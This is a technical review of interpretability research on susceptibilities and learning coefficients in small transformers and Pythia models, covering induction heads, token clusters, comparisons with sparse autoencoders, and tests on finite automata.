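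The match is looser than the shared label suggests, because Wang and colleagues define Dyck patterns broadly enough to include quotation marks, "neither ... nor", and a question word followed by a question mark. Head 1:3 specialises mainly in these verbal constructions, while the right-delimiter pattern consists of brackets and similar symbols. Only 0:7 and 1:5 have a known connection with literal brackets. The automatic classification explained 23.4 per cent of the tokens that depended most on 0:7, compared with 98 per cent for 1:5.

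Head 1:4 also has a positive loading, and Baker and colleagues call its role unclear. It helps complete phrases such as "keep ... safe" and parts of web addresses, which they suggest could count as brackets in a general sense. A definition this loose would cover a large share of the multigram heads. Baker and colleagues also say that this component matches known structure less clearly than the induction component does. The question cannot yet be settled using the other seeds, because Wang and colleagues did not separately identify the bracket-matching heads in those networks.

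### What the components add

The induction component accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variance in layer 0 and less than half a per cent in layer 1, but it can still be important. A response common to every head can account for most of the variance without showing how the heads differ. Any division into modules has to come from the remaining variance, which was 4.66 per cent of the total in layer 0 and 0.86 per cent in layer 1. The estimates therefore have to be accurate enough to preserve small differences between nearly identical columns.

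The analysis also identifies fewer modules than the description "multigram and induction heads" suggests. The induction heads and their partners form a group with a known common task. The multigram heads are on the other side of the component because the loadings have to balance, and the component doesn't show that they work together. Wang and colleagues had found evidence of such cooperation by other means. In the original network, head 1:5 relies on the layer 0 multigram heads to close nested brackets, but much less to close simple ones. PCA on separate layers cannot detect this kind of dependence.

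The groups were known before this experiment. The usual check with repeated random sequences finds induction heads without sampling weights. Wang and colleagues had also used an earlier tool from the same research programme, the refined LLC, to cluster the heads by how their values changed during training. Four clustering algorithms all separated the induction heads from the rest of layer 1. With more clusters, the bracket-matching heads, 1:3 and 1:5, formed their own pair, which is a cleaner separation than the third component gives.

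Susceptibilities do have two advantages over that tool. First, the response matrix recovers the induction heads using only the final checkpoint, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote that they could not confidently cluster the heads without following them through training. Second, the token scores indicate what distinguishes the groups. PCA used none of the labels, so someone who knew nothing about induction could have found the five heads, looked at the tokens at the negative end of the component, and noticed that these tokens complete repeated pairs.

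The same procedure may not work on a larger network. PCA returns at most as many components as the matrix has columns, which is eight per layer here, and these must be at right angles to each other. If a model had learned hundreds of patterns, PCA would have to represent them with a limited number of directions, most of which would mix several patterns. Baker and colleagues do not expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models. They describe their study as evidence that simple analysis finds simple patterns in simple models, and leave open whether more complex analysis can find complex patterns. In larger models they also use UMAP, which draws a low-dimensional map that keeps similar points close together. Gordon and colleagues later combined such maps with clustering to look for patterns in Pythia-14M.

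## How response patterns form during training

A final checkpoint shows which heads respond alike, but not when they began to do so or whether they once had other functions. Researchers at Timaeus were studying this history before susceptibilities existed. In the 2024 study that supplied the head labels, Wang and colleagues estimated each head's refined LLC at checkpoints throughout training. Susceptibilities grew out of this attempt to find out which data had shaped which head.

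### Sixteen diverging curves

For each estimate, the sampler varied only one head's weights and recorded how much the loss typically rose. This produced sixteen curves of complexity against training time. The curves start out similar and then diverge, but heads of the same type end up with curves of similar height and shape. Turning points in the LLC of the whole network divide the run into five stages.

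| Stage | Approximate steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The network learns common pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns multigrams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,500 | Induction heads begin to form |
| LM5 | 17,500–50,000 | Not determined |

By the end of training, the layer 1 heads with low LLCs were those that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with higher LLCs had memorised more multigrams. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as complexity, but Wang and colleagues got nearly the same final ranking from ablation, which takes less compute. They replaced each head's output with its output on a different, random input and measured the increase in loss. The LLC curves over training were more useful than the final values, because they separated induction head 1:6 from the multigram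 heads more clearly than ablation did.

The match between clusters of curves and types of head is less independent than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. With only eight curves per layer, the standard measures of cluster quality gave little guidance. Applying the clusters from the first run to three more training runs provides better evidence. Most heads fell into the right group, although one previous-token head in seed 2 was grouped with the current-token heads, and the current-token head in seed 3 did not stand out.

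The second part of the study compared the LLCs of the two induction heads on different data. On the original training text, the LLCs were nearly identical at the end of training. On computer code, head 1:6 had a much higher LLC than head 1:7, which suggested that it had specialised in the repetitions found in code. Ablation supported this, since the predictions that worsened most without head 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

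The LLCs on code also indicated that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. To check the timing, Wang and colleagues disabled one head at a time and measured how much the network benefited from a longer context, using the drop in loss from the 50th token of a context to the 500th. With 1:7 disabled, this benefit grew at about the time the LLC of 1:6 on code peaked. With 1:6 disabled, it grew at about the time the LLC of 1:7 on code peaked.

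Comparing a head's LLC on two kinds of text is a coarse version of measuring a susceptibility. The comparison replaces all the data at once, and each new dataset needs its own sampling run. Both methods are less well justified during training, because a checkpoint is unlikely to be at a minimum while the loss is still falling. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ordering of their LLC estimates more than the values.

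### Drawing the responses as a map

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues computed susceptibility vectors for the same transformer at successive checkpoints. They compared each token to a cell in an embryo, and the sixteen responses in its vector to the activity of the cell's genes. Biologists often use UMAP to map gene activity data, and Wang and colleagues used it to map 260,000 tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

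UMAP first finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, here the 45 tokens with the most similar vectors. It then arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that neighbours stay close together and other points lie further apart. Tokens that are close on the map therefore usually have similar vectors. The distance between remote groups is much less informative, because the method is designed to preserve only local relations. UMAP also tends to draw all regions at about the same density, so a tight cluster can take up as much room as a loose one. If the number of neighbours is too small, UMAP can break a continuous cloud into separate groups.

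Wang and colleagues redrew the maps with between 15 and the equivalent of 8,000 neighbours, and kept only features that appeared in every version. This is a good check against islands that depend on one setting, but it cannot detect errors in the susceptibilities themselves, such as those that related tokens share because they use the same sampling chains.

The final map is long and thin, and Wang and colleagues call it the rainbow serpent because they colour the tokens by pattern. Its length follows the response that all heads share, and its width follows the second principal component. The patterns emerge in this order:

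1. At step 900 the shared response accounts for 98.81 per cent of the variance, and the map is little more than a line with the patterns mixed along it.
2. By step 9,000 word starts have moved toward one end and word endings toward the other. A group of spacing tokens has broken away, but the main body still looks scrambled.
3. By step 17,500 the body is thicker, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other. The detached spacing tokens have rejoined it at one end.
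4. By the end of training they have joined it at a second point and form a fin.

The map is easy to misread, and the study itself describes it inconsistently. One passage puts word starts at the end where responses are most positive, and another puts them at the opposite end. The second is correct, because word starts are common among the most negative principal component scores.

### The growth of the response to induction patterns

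The maps cannot show whether responses get larger, because Wang and colleagues standardise the matrix before drawing each one. To measure size, they use per-pattern susceptibilities, which are each head's average response to all the tokens that fit a pattern, computed from about 2 million tokens. For induction patterns, the averages in both layers are slightly below zero until about step 2,000. They then rise slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when they start to rise rapidly.

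This timing agrees with measurements that don't involve sampling. Scores on the standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated sequences, change most during LM4. A measure of how strongly the induction heads read the output of the previous-token heads starts rising around step 2,000 and rises faster from about step 8,500. The slow early rise in the susceptibilities may therefore reflect the two halves of the circuit connecting before the network can copy well.

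*Patterning* reports that the raw susceptibilities to induction patterns end up positive in all sixteen heads, and that the induction heads differ from the others only in the size of the response. Under the usual sign rule, a positive susceptibility means suppression, so every head increasingly suppresses induction patterns while the network is learning to predict them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the induction circuit comes to "express" these patterns.

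The explanation suggested earlier for word endings would fit here too. The better the network predicts repeated tokens, the more their loss can rise when the weights are disturbed, which would make every head's estimated response more positive. If so, the average response grows mainly with how well the network predicts the pattern. The differences between heads are better evidence about the circuit.

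A measurement that does not use UMAP also supports the thickening of the map. Among induction tokens alone, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 per cent at step 9,000 to 6.4 per cent at step 17,500, so these tokens had begun to produce a different pattern of responses across the heads. But this component mainly contrasts the two layers, so the thickening alone is not enough to identify the heads responsible.

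### The spacing fin

The fin consists of spacing tokens, such as spaces and newlines, that follow a run of other spacing tokens. An ordinary space between two words lies in the main body. The runs get longer on average toward the outer rim of the fin, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces. Wang and colleagues had no prior hypothesis about such runs, so this is the first structure in the programme that researchers found by looking at responses instead of checking them against known heads.

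The link with run length also appears without the UMAP map. Wang and colleagues averaged the sixteen responses for spacing tokens preceded by at least a given number of spacing tokens, and the averages changed as that number rose. The shape of the fin is less certain, because it does not appear in a plot of the first three principal components, where the same tokens form a dense cluster. The other thirteen components, which must contain whatever sets the fin apart, account for 1.6 per cent of the variance. UMAP evens out density, so it may have stretched a compact group into a large one.

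Wang and colleagues infer from the fin that the network develops a way to distinguish spacing tokens and count them, possibly spread over many heads. There is good evidence that it distinguishes these tokens, but counting is a stronger claim. Another space usually becomes easier to predict as a run of spaces gets longer, and this could change the responses gradually even if the network does not count. One could test for counting by checking whether the network can predict where a run ends, for example when a line of code has to match the indentation of the line above. Wang and colleagues do not explain the mechanism.

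Wang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that head 0:0 spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text at step 8,500, but had largely stopped doing so by the end of training. They also found that heads 1:1 and 1:2 help to predict several spaces or newlines in a row. Head 0:0 showed this pattern at about the time when the spacing tokens separated from the others on the map, so it is an obvious place to start looking for a mechanism, although nobody has yet shown that the attention pattern and the separation are connected.

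All four training runs produce a fin and a similar arrangement of the other patterns, which is good evidence that the fin is not an accident of one network or one set of sampling chains. The way it forms varies, with the spacing tokens breaking away from the body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. The small vocabulary, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens, may also make the fin more prominent. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet trained a network on text without long runs of spaces, and the fin largely lost its shape.

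### What the history adds

Baker and colleagues studied training history with the PCA described earlier, which used whole-dataset responses at 29 checkpoints, without a map or single-token responses. Each row of their matrix holds the responses to one dataset at one checkpoint, so each column follows one head through training.

This analysis is a partly independent check on the division between multigram and induction heads in layer 1. It can separate heads whose responses grow at different times even if they end up alike, which is impossible from the final checkpoint alone. However, 19 of the 29 checkpoints come before step 8,500, so most rows describe a network in which the induction heads had not begun to form. This may be why the induction heads load strongly only on the third component. The analysis also covers only one training run and uses the same sampler as the per-token results.

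So far, the training history has added little to the final checkpoint for finding groups of heads. PCA on the final responses separates the induction heads in all four runs, and the fin is visible on the final map. The detachment of the spacing tokens, a striking event visible only in the history, does not occur in every run.

The history is more informative about heads that change function. Wang and colleagues disabled heads at step 8,500 and again at the end of training. They found that head 0:0 at first completed phrases such as "years ago", a task that head 1:0 later took over. Head 0:7 at first completed words such as "transformation" and later helped match brackets. An analysis of only the final network would miss these earlier roles. But the evidence for them comes from ablation, and nobody has shown that susceptibilities would reveal the same changes.

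Heads that are grouped together at the end of training can develop at different times. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 belong together in the final response matrix because they respond to the same patterns, but they formed thousands of steps apart, and their LLC curves fall into separate clusters when the number of clusters is large enough. The two heads form one module if a module is a set of parts that do the same work at the end of training, but they may not if the parts must also develop together.

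## Clusters of responses and patterns in the data

Because PCA can separate only a limited number of patterns, Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by the similarity of their susceptibility vectors. In Pythia-14M they found 510 groups, most of which have an obvious theme, such as closing quotation marks or the names of months. To explain why such groups form, they use a definition of a pattern in text from Chen and Murfet's *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025).

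### Patterns as modes

Imagine a table with a column for every possible context x of some fixed length and a row for every token y. Each entry is q(y|x), the probability that y comes next in the training text. The table describes only the text and would be the same for any network. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of simpler tables:

q(y|x) = Σ_α s_α v_α(x) u_α(y).

Each term in the sum is a mode, numbered by α. The context pattern v_α gives every context a loading, the continuation pattern u_α gives every token a loading, and the singular value s_α measures the mode's strength. The continuation patterns have length one and are at right angles to each other. The context patterns meet the same conditions when each context is weighted by its frequency in the training text.

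The simplest mode is what Chen and Murfet call an absolute bigram, in which y always follows x and never follows anything else. Each such pair has its own mode, with singular value √q(x).

Gordon and colleagues work out a slightly richer example, in which a sentence has just ended with a full stop. The example has three equally common contexts. A capitalised word always comes next in the "capital" context, a newline always comes next in the "newline" context, and either can come next in the "ambiguous" context. If the two continuations are equally likely in the ambiguous context, the table has two modes. The shared mode has singular value 0.71 and loads on both continuations at 0.71. The contrast mode has singular value 0.58 and loads on the capitalised word at 0.71 and the newline at −0.71.

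| Context | Loading on shared mode | Loading on contrast mode | Probability of capitalised word | Probability of newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1 | 1.22 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Newline | 1 | −1.22 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

The first number in each sum is the shared mode's contribution, which is always 0.71 × 1 × 0.71 = 0.5, and the second is the contrast mode's. The ambiguous context has no loading on the contrast mode because it does not distinguish the two continuations.

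Modes do not always match patterns that a reader would name. Suppose a capitalised word follows the ambiguous context 90 per cent of the time. The ambiguous context still has no loading on the second mode, but the first mode now loads nine times as heavily on the capitalised word as on the newline. The second loads nine times as heavily on the newline as on the capitalised word, with opposite signs. If the ambiguous context never occurred, the text would consist of two absolute bigrams of equal strength, and the SVD could return either the two bigrams or their sum and difference. The modes therefore depend on the whole mix of contexts, and sometimes they are not unique.

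Chen and Murfet also computed approximate modes from the Pile. In one of the strongest modes for two-token contexts, "to" follows "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". Its singular value is 46, which about 2,100 contexts would produce if "to" followed every one. In another mode, a closing bracket follows contexts such as "(ii". These patterns are recognisable, which supports the definition. However, the calculation did not weight contexts by frequency, so its results are not exactly the theory's modes.

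### From tokens to modes

The modes provide another way to write a per-token loss. For token y in context x, define the propensity of a pair of modes (α, β) as

s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x) u_β(y).

The propensity depends only on the text. It combines the context pattern of mode α with the continuation pattern of mode β, and the two modes may be different. After adding patterns with singular value zero to complete the set, one can write any function of context and token as a combination of these products. For the per-token loss this gives

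ℓ_xy(w) = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) Φ_αβ(w), where Φ_αβ(w) = Σ_xy q(x) v_α(x) u_β(y) ℓ_xy(w).

Φ_αβ is a sum of the network's losses, each weighted by how well its context and token fit the pair of modes. The population loss has the simpler form L(w) = Σ_α s_α Φ_αα(w), because the SVD of q(y|x) contains only matching pairs.

Now define the response of component C to a pair of modes as χ^C_αβ = −Cov[φ_C, Φ_αβ]. Putting both expressions into the definition of the per-token susceptibility, and collecting the components into vectors, gives

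χ_xy = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄, with χ̄ = Σ_α s_α χ_αα.

Each term is the product of a number that depends only on the text and a vector that depends on the network. The vector χ̄ is the same for every token and makes the susceptibilities average to zero.

Stacking these equations for many probes gives the factorisation that Baker and colleagues used to justify PCA:

X = CP.

In this equation, C is a matrix, not a component. Its rows correspond to probes and its columns to pairs of modes. Each entry measures how far the probe shifts the data along that pair. Each entry of P is one component's response to one pair of modes. Baker and colleagues derive the equation for shifts that change which tokens follow each context but not how frequent the contexts are. A broader probe, such as replacing general text with computer code, changes both.

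Researchers can estimate X but cannot observe its factors, C and P. Computing C would require the full table of next-token probabilities. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so this table would need more than 2.5 billion columns for two-token contexts alone, compared with 32 in the response matrix for Pythia-14M. Measuring P directly would require a change in the data that affects only one pair of modes. Countless choices of C and P would produce the same X, so recovering the modes from X requires further assumptions.

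The derivation also works for any complete set of orthogonal patterns, including randomly chosen ones, so SVD modes are not special in the equation. Modes help explain clusters only if the network responds strongly to fairly few of them. This is an assumption about networks that needs experimental evidence.

### Why similar tokens should have similar responses

Gordon and colleagues argue that if y follows x for much the same reasons that y′ follows x′, the two pairs have similar propensities and therefore similar susceptibility vectors. Tokens that share one strong mode would then form a cluster, provided the network responds to that mode. They compare clusters to spectral lines, the frequencies at which a material strongly absorbs or emits light.

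The argument needs a correction, because two different pairs never have similar complete propensity profiles. The profiles record exactly which token occurred in which context, so with the definitions above they are always at right angles. Two pairs can agree on the leading modes, but they must then differ on others, and their susceptibility vectors are close only if the network responds weakly to those other modes.

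In the full-stop example, suppose a network predicts capitalised words and newlines with equal probability after every full stop, and small changes in its weights shift this prediction equally in all three contexts. The loss on a capitalised word is then the same in every context, so the weighted sums that use the contrast mode's context pattern cancel to zero. The network does not respond to that pattern, and all capitalised words after full stops have the same susceptibility vector. If the network's predictions later vary separately across the contexts, the response to the contrast mode can become non-zero and the vectors can separate.

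This is why modes that a network has not learned should not appear in the response matrix. Gordon and colleagues expect the response to a mode to be near zero early in training and to grow as the network develops structure for it. The late growth of responses to induction patterns in the small transformer fits this. Strictly, though, the response is zero when predictions along the mode and the component loss do not vary together as the weights change. An unlearned mode may not meet this condition, because random changes to the weights could disturb predictions along a mode that the network has never used to predict better.

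Chen and Murfet give two reasons to expect networks to be insensitive to weak modes. A network has limited capacity for memorising pairs of tokens, and it may need to learn broad distinctions before finer ones. They define a network as insensitive to these modes if removing them from the data distribution hardly changes the gradient of the loss. They prove that, under this condition, an SGLD chain on the original data stays close to a chain on the simplified data with the same random noise. The estimated LLC then describes the simplified distribution.

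The theorem was written for the LLC, and it assumes the insensitivity that needs explaining. It also requires the pull toward the checkpoint to be stronger than the loss in every direction. For Pythia-14M, where the pull is set to 300 and the inverse temperature to 3, the curvature of the loss would have to stay below 100 throughout the region the chains explore.

Linking each cluster to one mode also requires assuming that a token's propensities are large for only a few pairs of modes, mainly matching ones. An absolute bigram satisfies this assumption exactly, but the full-stop example does not. For a capitalised word after the capital context, the two mismatched pairs have the same propensities as the two matching pairs (0.71 and 0.87). A cluster may therefore reflect several modes at once, even when the pattern is simple.

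### From 780,000 tokens to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues presented their experiment at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, 780,000 in total, and estimated how 32 components of Pythia-14M responded to each token. They call the components attention heads, but they list 410 components for Pythia-410M, which has only 384 heads, so that count must include other parts of the network.

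After standardising the columns and subtracting each row's mean, they looked for clusters as follows.

1. Connect each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibility vectors.
2. Give each connection the weight exp(−d²/(σσ′)), where d is the distance between the two vectors and σ and σ′ are the distances from each token to its 45th neighbour. This adjusts for how crowded each region is.
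3. Pick a random token that the procedure has not yet dealt with, called the seed.
4. Rank the tokens around the seed by personalised PageRank. A random walker moves along the connections and returns to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step, and a token's rank is the share of time the walker spends there. An approximation limits the search to about 10,000 tokens.
5. Go down the ranking and compute the conductance of the top two tokens, the top three, and so on. Keep the set with the lowest conductance.
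6. If this set has fewer than 20 tokens, discard the seed as an isolated point. If it contains more than 99 per cent of the ranked tokens, treat them as part of the dense main body and set them all aside. Otherwise record the set as a cluster and set its tokens aside.
7. Choose another seed, and stop when fewer than 0.1 per cent of the tokens remain.

Conductance measures how poorly a set of tokens is separated from the rest of the graph. It is the total weight of the connections that leave the set, divided by the sum of its tokens' degrees, where a token's degree is the total weight of its connections. (If the set has more than half the total degree, the divisor is the sum of the remaining tokens' degrees instead.) For example, if a set's degrees add up to 4,000 and the connections leaving it have a total weight of 800, its conductance is 0.2. A small random set has a conductance near 1,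 because almost all of its connections lead outside.

Most early seeds fall in the main body, where no boundary stands out. Setting these tokens aside lets later seeds reach the smaller groups around it. This procedure improves on picking out islands by eye on a UMAP plot because it works on the original vectors and anyone can repeat it.

However, the number of clusters, 510, depends on the settings and is not the number of distinct patterns. As written, the procedure sets no maximum conductance, so it can accept a poorly separated set. Several clusters also have nearly the same description, such as three for "and" in lists. The average cluster has 976 tokens, so the clusters cover at most 64 per cent of the sample. The remaining tokens are isolated points or part of the main body. Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the settings make little difference, though they can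 move cluster boundaries.

A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers checked the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens. The clusters range in size from 7,071 prepositions to a few dozen instances of one symbol. They include months and seasons, conjunctive adverbs such as "therefore", indentation in code, and the True or False answers to mathematics problems.

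### Tokens grouped by role

Gordon and colleagues found that instances of many common symbols fall into different groups according to the symbol's role, so the responses depend on more than which token comes next.

| Token | Role in one cluster | Role in another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Multiplication | Marking emphasis in formatted text |
| Full stop | Decimal point | End of a sentence |
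| Opening bracket | Start of a function's argument | Label of a multiple-choice option |
| Dollar sign | Start of a typeset formula | End of a typeset formula |
| 00 | Minutes in a time | Part of a hexadecimal number |

Different tokens can also share a cluster when they are used in similar ways. One cluster contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w when they follow a multiplication sign. Another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and a third contains the exponents 4 to 7. Closing quotation marks cluster with combined tokens such as a comma followed by a quotation mark. Opening quotation marks lie elsewhere, even though they are often the same character.

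In the small transformer, one head's responses had already separated "to" in prose from "to" in typesetting commands, and Baker and colleagues found a similar split for the slash in induction head 1:7. On posts from the forum Hacker News, the responses were positive for slashes in web addresses and negative for slashes joining alternatives, as in "saving/committing". In the Enron emails, slashes in web addresses again had positive responses, but the other group, which included slashes in dates, was larger and had responses closer to zero. The results for Pythia extend these findings from selected tokens and single heads to hundreds of patterns across the whole network.

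These examples show that susceptibility vectors contain information about context. They are weaker evidence for Gordon and colleagues' suggestion that the network computes the predictions differently, because tokens with different roles usually also have different neighbours and come from different kinds of text. The separation is also imperfect, since the label of one multiplication cluster mentions formatting tokens too.

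Some clusters correspond to successive parts of a longer structure. In web pages, separate clusters correspond to the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes, the start of the closing tag and the name inside it. Gordon and colleagues call such sequences networks of linked clusters, and describe others for blocks of code, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. They explain these sequences through modes at different context lengths, since predicting a closing tag requires knowing which tag was opened earlier. But they infer the links from what the clusters contain, which does not show that the parts of the neural network responding to linked patterns interact.

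The 510 clusters are groups of tokens, which are the rows of the response matrix. They are not 510 modules, because a module is a group of components, which are the columns. The matrix for Pythia-14M has only 32 columns, and subtracting the row means leaves at most 31 independent directions, so most clusters must differ in how strongly they involve the same components. Finding modules would require identifying which components consistently respond together across clusters.

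Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the loss matters by setting the inverse temperature to zero. The sampled weights then follow a Gaussian distribution around the checkpoint regardless of the loss, although the covariance still uses the losses at those weights. The same clustering procedure found 288 clusters, averaging 567 tokens each. They covered at most 21 per cent of the tokens and usually contained a narrower range of tokens than the original clusters. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters, and there was no cluster for the bracket that opens a web tag. The components also responded more alike, with the first principal component accounting for 87 per cent of the variance, up from 71 per cent.

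The test shows that favouring weights with low loss adds detail, even at an inverse temperature of only 3, but that many groups of tokens appear without it. Tokens whose losses vary together under random changes to the weights can form clusters even if the sampler ignores the loss.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to describe the internal activity of a larger one. At each token, the larger network produces a list of numbers called activations. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero, then reconstructs the original activations from the longer list. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text where it is active.

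This approach uses activations and does not sample weights, so agreement with it would be useful evidence. Gordon and colleagues took autoencoders that Lan and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. They cover three middle layers. Each translates 512 activations into 32,768 features using

z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc) and â = W_dec z + b_dec,

where a is the list of activations, z the list of features and â the reconstruction. The matrices W and the offsets b come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

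To find features that matched a cluster, the researchers sampled up to 30 of its tokens and ran the model on a window of about 60 tokens around each one. A feature counted as unusually active at a sampled token if its value there was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for the window. It matched the cluster if it was unusually active at 80 per cent or more of the sampled tokens. By this measure, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature.

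Most matching features were also specific to their cluster. Almost all were unusually active on less than 5 per cent of tokens from 20 randomly chosen other clusters. For example, the feature that matched the cluster of True and False answers was active on 90 per cent of that cluster's sampled tokens and 0.2 per cent of the others.

Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. An autoencoder can describe one token with several features, whereas the clustering is meant to assign it to a single group. A token that fits two patterns may therefore appear in a cluster for one while its strongest feature represents the other. The two models also differ in size. They take the result to show that the methods are consistent, but not that clusters and features correspond one to one.

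The cluster list shows how sensitive the match rate is. One cluster of opening brackets after function names in mathematics problems has a matching feature, but another with almost the same description has none. A single feature also matches all three clusters for "and" in lists, so the 259 matched clusters can't be counted as separate shared patterns.

The number of matches to expect by chance is also unclear. The three layers have 98,304 candidate features, and many clusters consist of one token in one kind of context. A group of tokens assembled by hand, such as every "and" after a comma, might well match a feature too. Applying the same test to groups based only on the token and its immediate neighbours would show how much of the agreement depends on susceptibilities.

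### What happens in larger models

Gordon and colleagues repeated the measurements on five larger Pythia models, using the same kinds of text. They first tested whether the original 510 sets of tokens still form clusters when a larger model's responses determine which tokens are neighbours. In every model up to 1.4 billion weights, these sets had conductance well below 1, while random sets of tokens had conductance near 1. The patterns are therefore not limited to the smallest model.

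However, a comparison with random sets is an easy test. The tokens in a cluster are usually the same token or share a neighbouring word, so almost any measurement that depends on either would place them closer together than random tokens. A cluster could also pass the test if different components produced it in each model. The result supports the claim that larger models respond to the same patterns in the text, but it doesn't show whether the clusters reflect the data or the model's own mechanisms.

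Fresh clustering in the larger models was less successful.

| Model | Components | Inverse temperature nβ | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 3 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 3 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | 3 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 3 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 10 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 10 | 249 |

Nearly all the clusters in the larger models were interpretable, but most of them repeated patterns already found in Pythia-14M. Larger models predict text better and have presumably learned more patterns, so the method is missing much of what distinguishes them from small models.

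Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling may be harder when there are more weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) gives this some support. The researchers ran SGLD on every component of a model at every checkpoint they studied, for a total of 49,588 estimates. The chains moved the weights well beyond the neighbourhood that the study's local measurements covered, so the researchers treated the results as responses to larger disturbances. They were estimating average changes in loss, with two chains and different settings, so the Pythia chains may not have gone equally far. Still, the finding shows that a penalty on distance may not keep a large model's weights as close to the checkpoint as intended.

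Distances between vectors may also become noisier as the number of components grows, which would make neighbours less reliable. The table only partly supports this explanation. Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56 components, but clustering found 104 fewer clusters in Pythia-70M. Pythia-160M has almost three times as many components as Pythia-70M but yielded more clusters.

A more optimistic possibility is that larger models respond to more modes. Each token's vector would then mix many responses, and tokens would lie between clusters instead of forming separate groups. The response matrix would still contain the information, and a method that lets a token belong to several patterns might recover it. Gordon and colleagues propose dictionary learning, the general technique behind sparse autoencoders, but leave it to future work.

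Repeating the estimates with independent chains would help distinguish these explanations. If poor sampling blurs the clusters, a token's vector should change noticeably from one set of chains to the next, whereas if the model responds to more patterns, the vector should stay about the same even though the vectors no longer form clear groups.

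## Tests on automata, physical data and reinforcement learning agents

When clustering finds fewer groups in a larger language model, researchers don't know how many it should have found. A system with a known program allows a stronger test, because researchers can work out in advance which parts handle which inputs and which parts are interchangeable, then check the response matrix against those predictions. They can also compare programs that give the same outputs by different methods, so that any difference in the responses must come from the method. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, ran this test on tens of thousands of small programs.

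### Making a program continuous

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its program is a table that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of current state and symbol read. These entries are discrete, so they cannot be changed slightly, as a neural network's weights can.

Snikkers and colleagues therefore replace each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values, as if the machine sometimes misread its table. These distributions serve as the weights. In the original program, every entry has its correct value with certainty. The loss depends on the probability that the noisy machine finishes in the wrong state, averaged over the input strings, so a correct program has zero loss. A component is one entry of the table, and a probe is one input string. The local posterior favours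 entries that are nearly certain to have their original values, and this preference replaces the Gaussian pull toward a checkpoint.

The experiments use finite automata, which only read and always move right, so only the next state can vary. Each automaton has a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂. The inputs are strings of As and Bs or strings of 0s and 1s, and the automaton must accept those that contain an A or a 0. The 28 test strings are one to three symbols long. Each component pairs one of the three non-final states with one of the four symbols or the blank that marks the end of a string. This gives 15 components, so the response matrix has 28 rows and 15 columns.

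### One automaton worked by hand

One automaton in the study uses s₁ only for strings it will accept and s₂ only for strings it will reject.

| Current state | Next state on A or 0 | Next state on B or 1 | Next state on a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | s₁ | Start | s₂ |
| s₁ | s₁ | s₁ | Accept |
| s₂ | s₂ | s₂ | Reject |

On the string BA, the automaton stays in the start state, moves to s₁ and then accepts. On BB, it stays in the start state twice, moves to s₂ and then rejects. Snikkers and colleagues call an automaton path-separable if its states, apart from the start state, can be divided into an accept side, which rejected strings never visit, and a reject side, which accepted strings never visit.

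Suppose the entry for a blank in s₂ wrongly leads to acceptance with probability e. Every rejected string uses this entry once, so its loss is −log(1 − e). Accepted strings never reach s₂, and their loss stays at zero. Since rejected strings make up 7/24 of the input distribution, the average loss K is −(7/24) log(1 − e).

To get numbers, suppose e is either 0 or 0.1, with equal probability. Then ⟨K⟩ = 0.0154 and ⟨K²⟩ = 0.0005. Let b be a string's average relative loss when all the entries vary. The hybrid covariance gives these responses:

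- accepted string: ⟨K²⟩ + ⟨K⟩b = 0.0005 + 0.0154b
- rejected string: ⟨K²⟩ − ⟨Kℓ⟩ + ⟨K⟩b = −0.0011 + 0.0154b

Here ℓ is the rejected string's own loss. An accepted string therefore has a non-zero response to an entry it never uses, as the general formula for uninvolved components predicts. But this response differs between accepted strings only through b, which is the same for every entry for a given string.

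The same argument applies to every entry on the reject side. Each gives the accepted strings responses of the form c + ab, with its own constants a and c. Every column in this block of the matrix is therefore a linear combination of the same two columns, one containing each string's b and the other all ones, so the block has rank at most 2. Snikkers and colleagues prove this bound for any path-separable Turing machine, both for accepted strings with reject-side entries and for rejected strings with accept-side entries. The proof requires that noise in an entry the machine does not read leaves the result unchanged.

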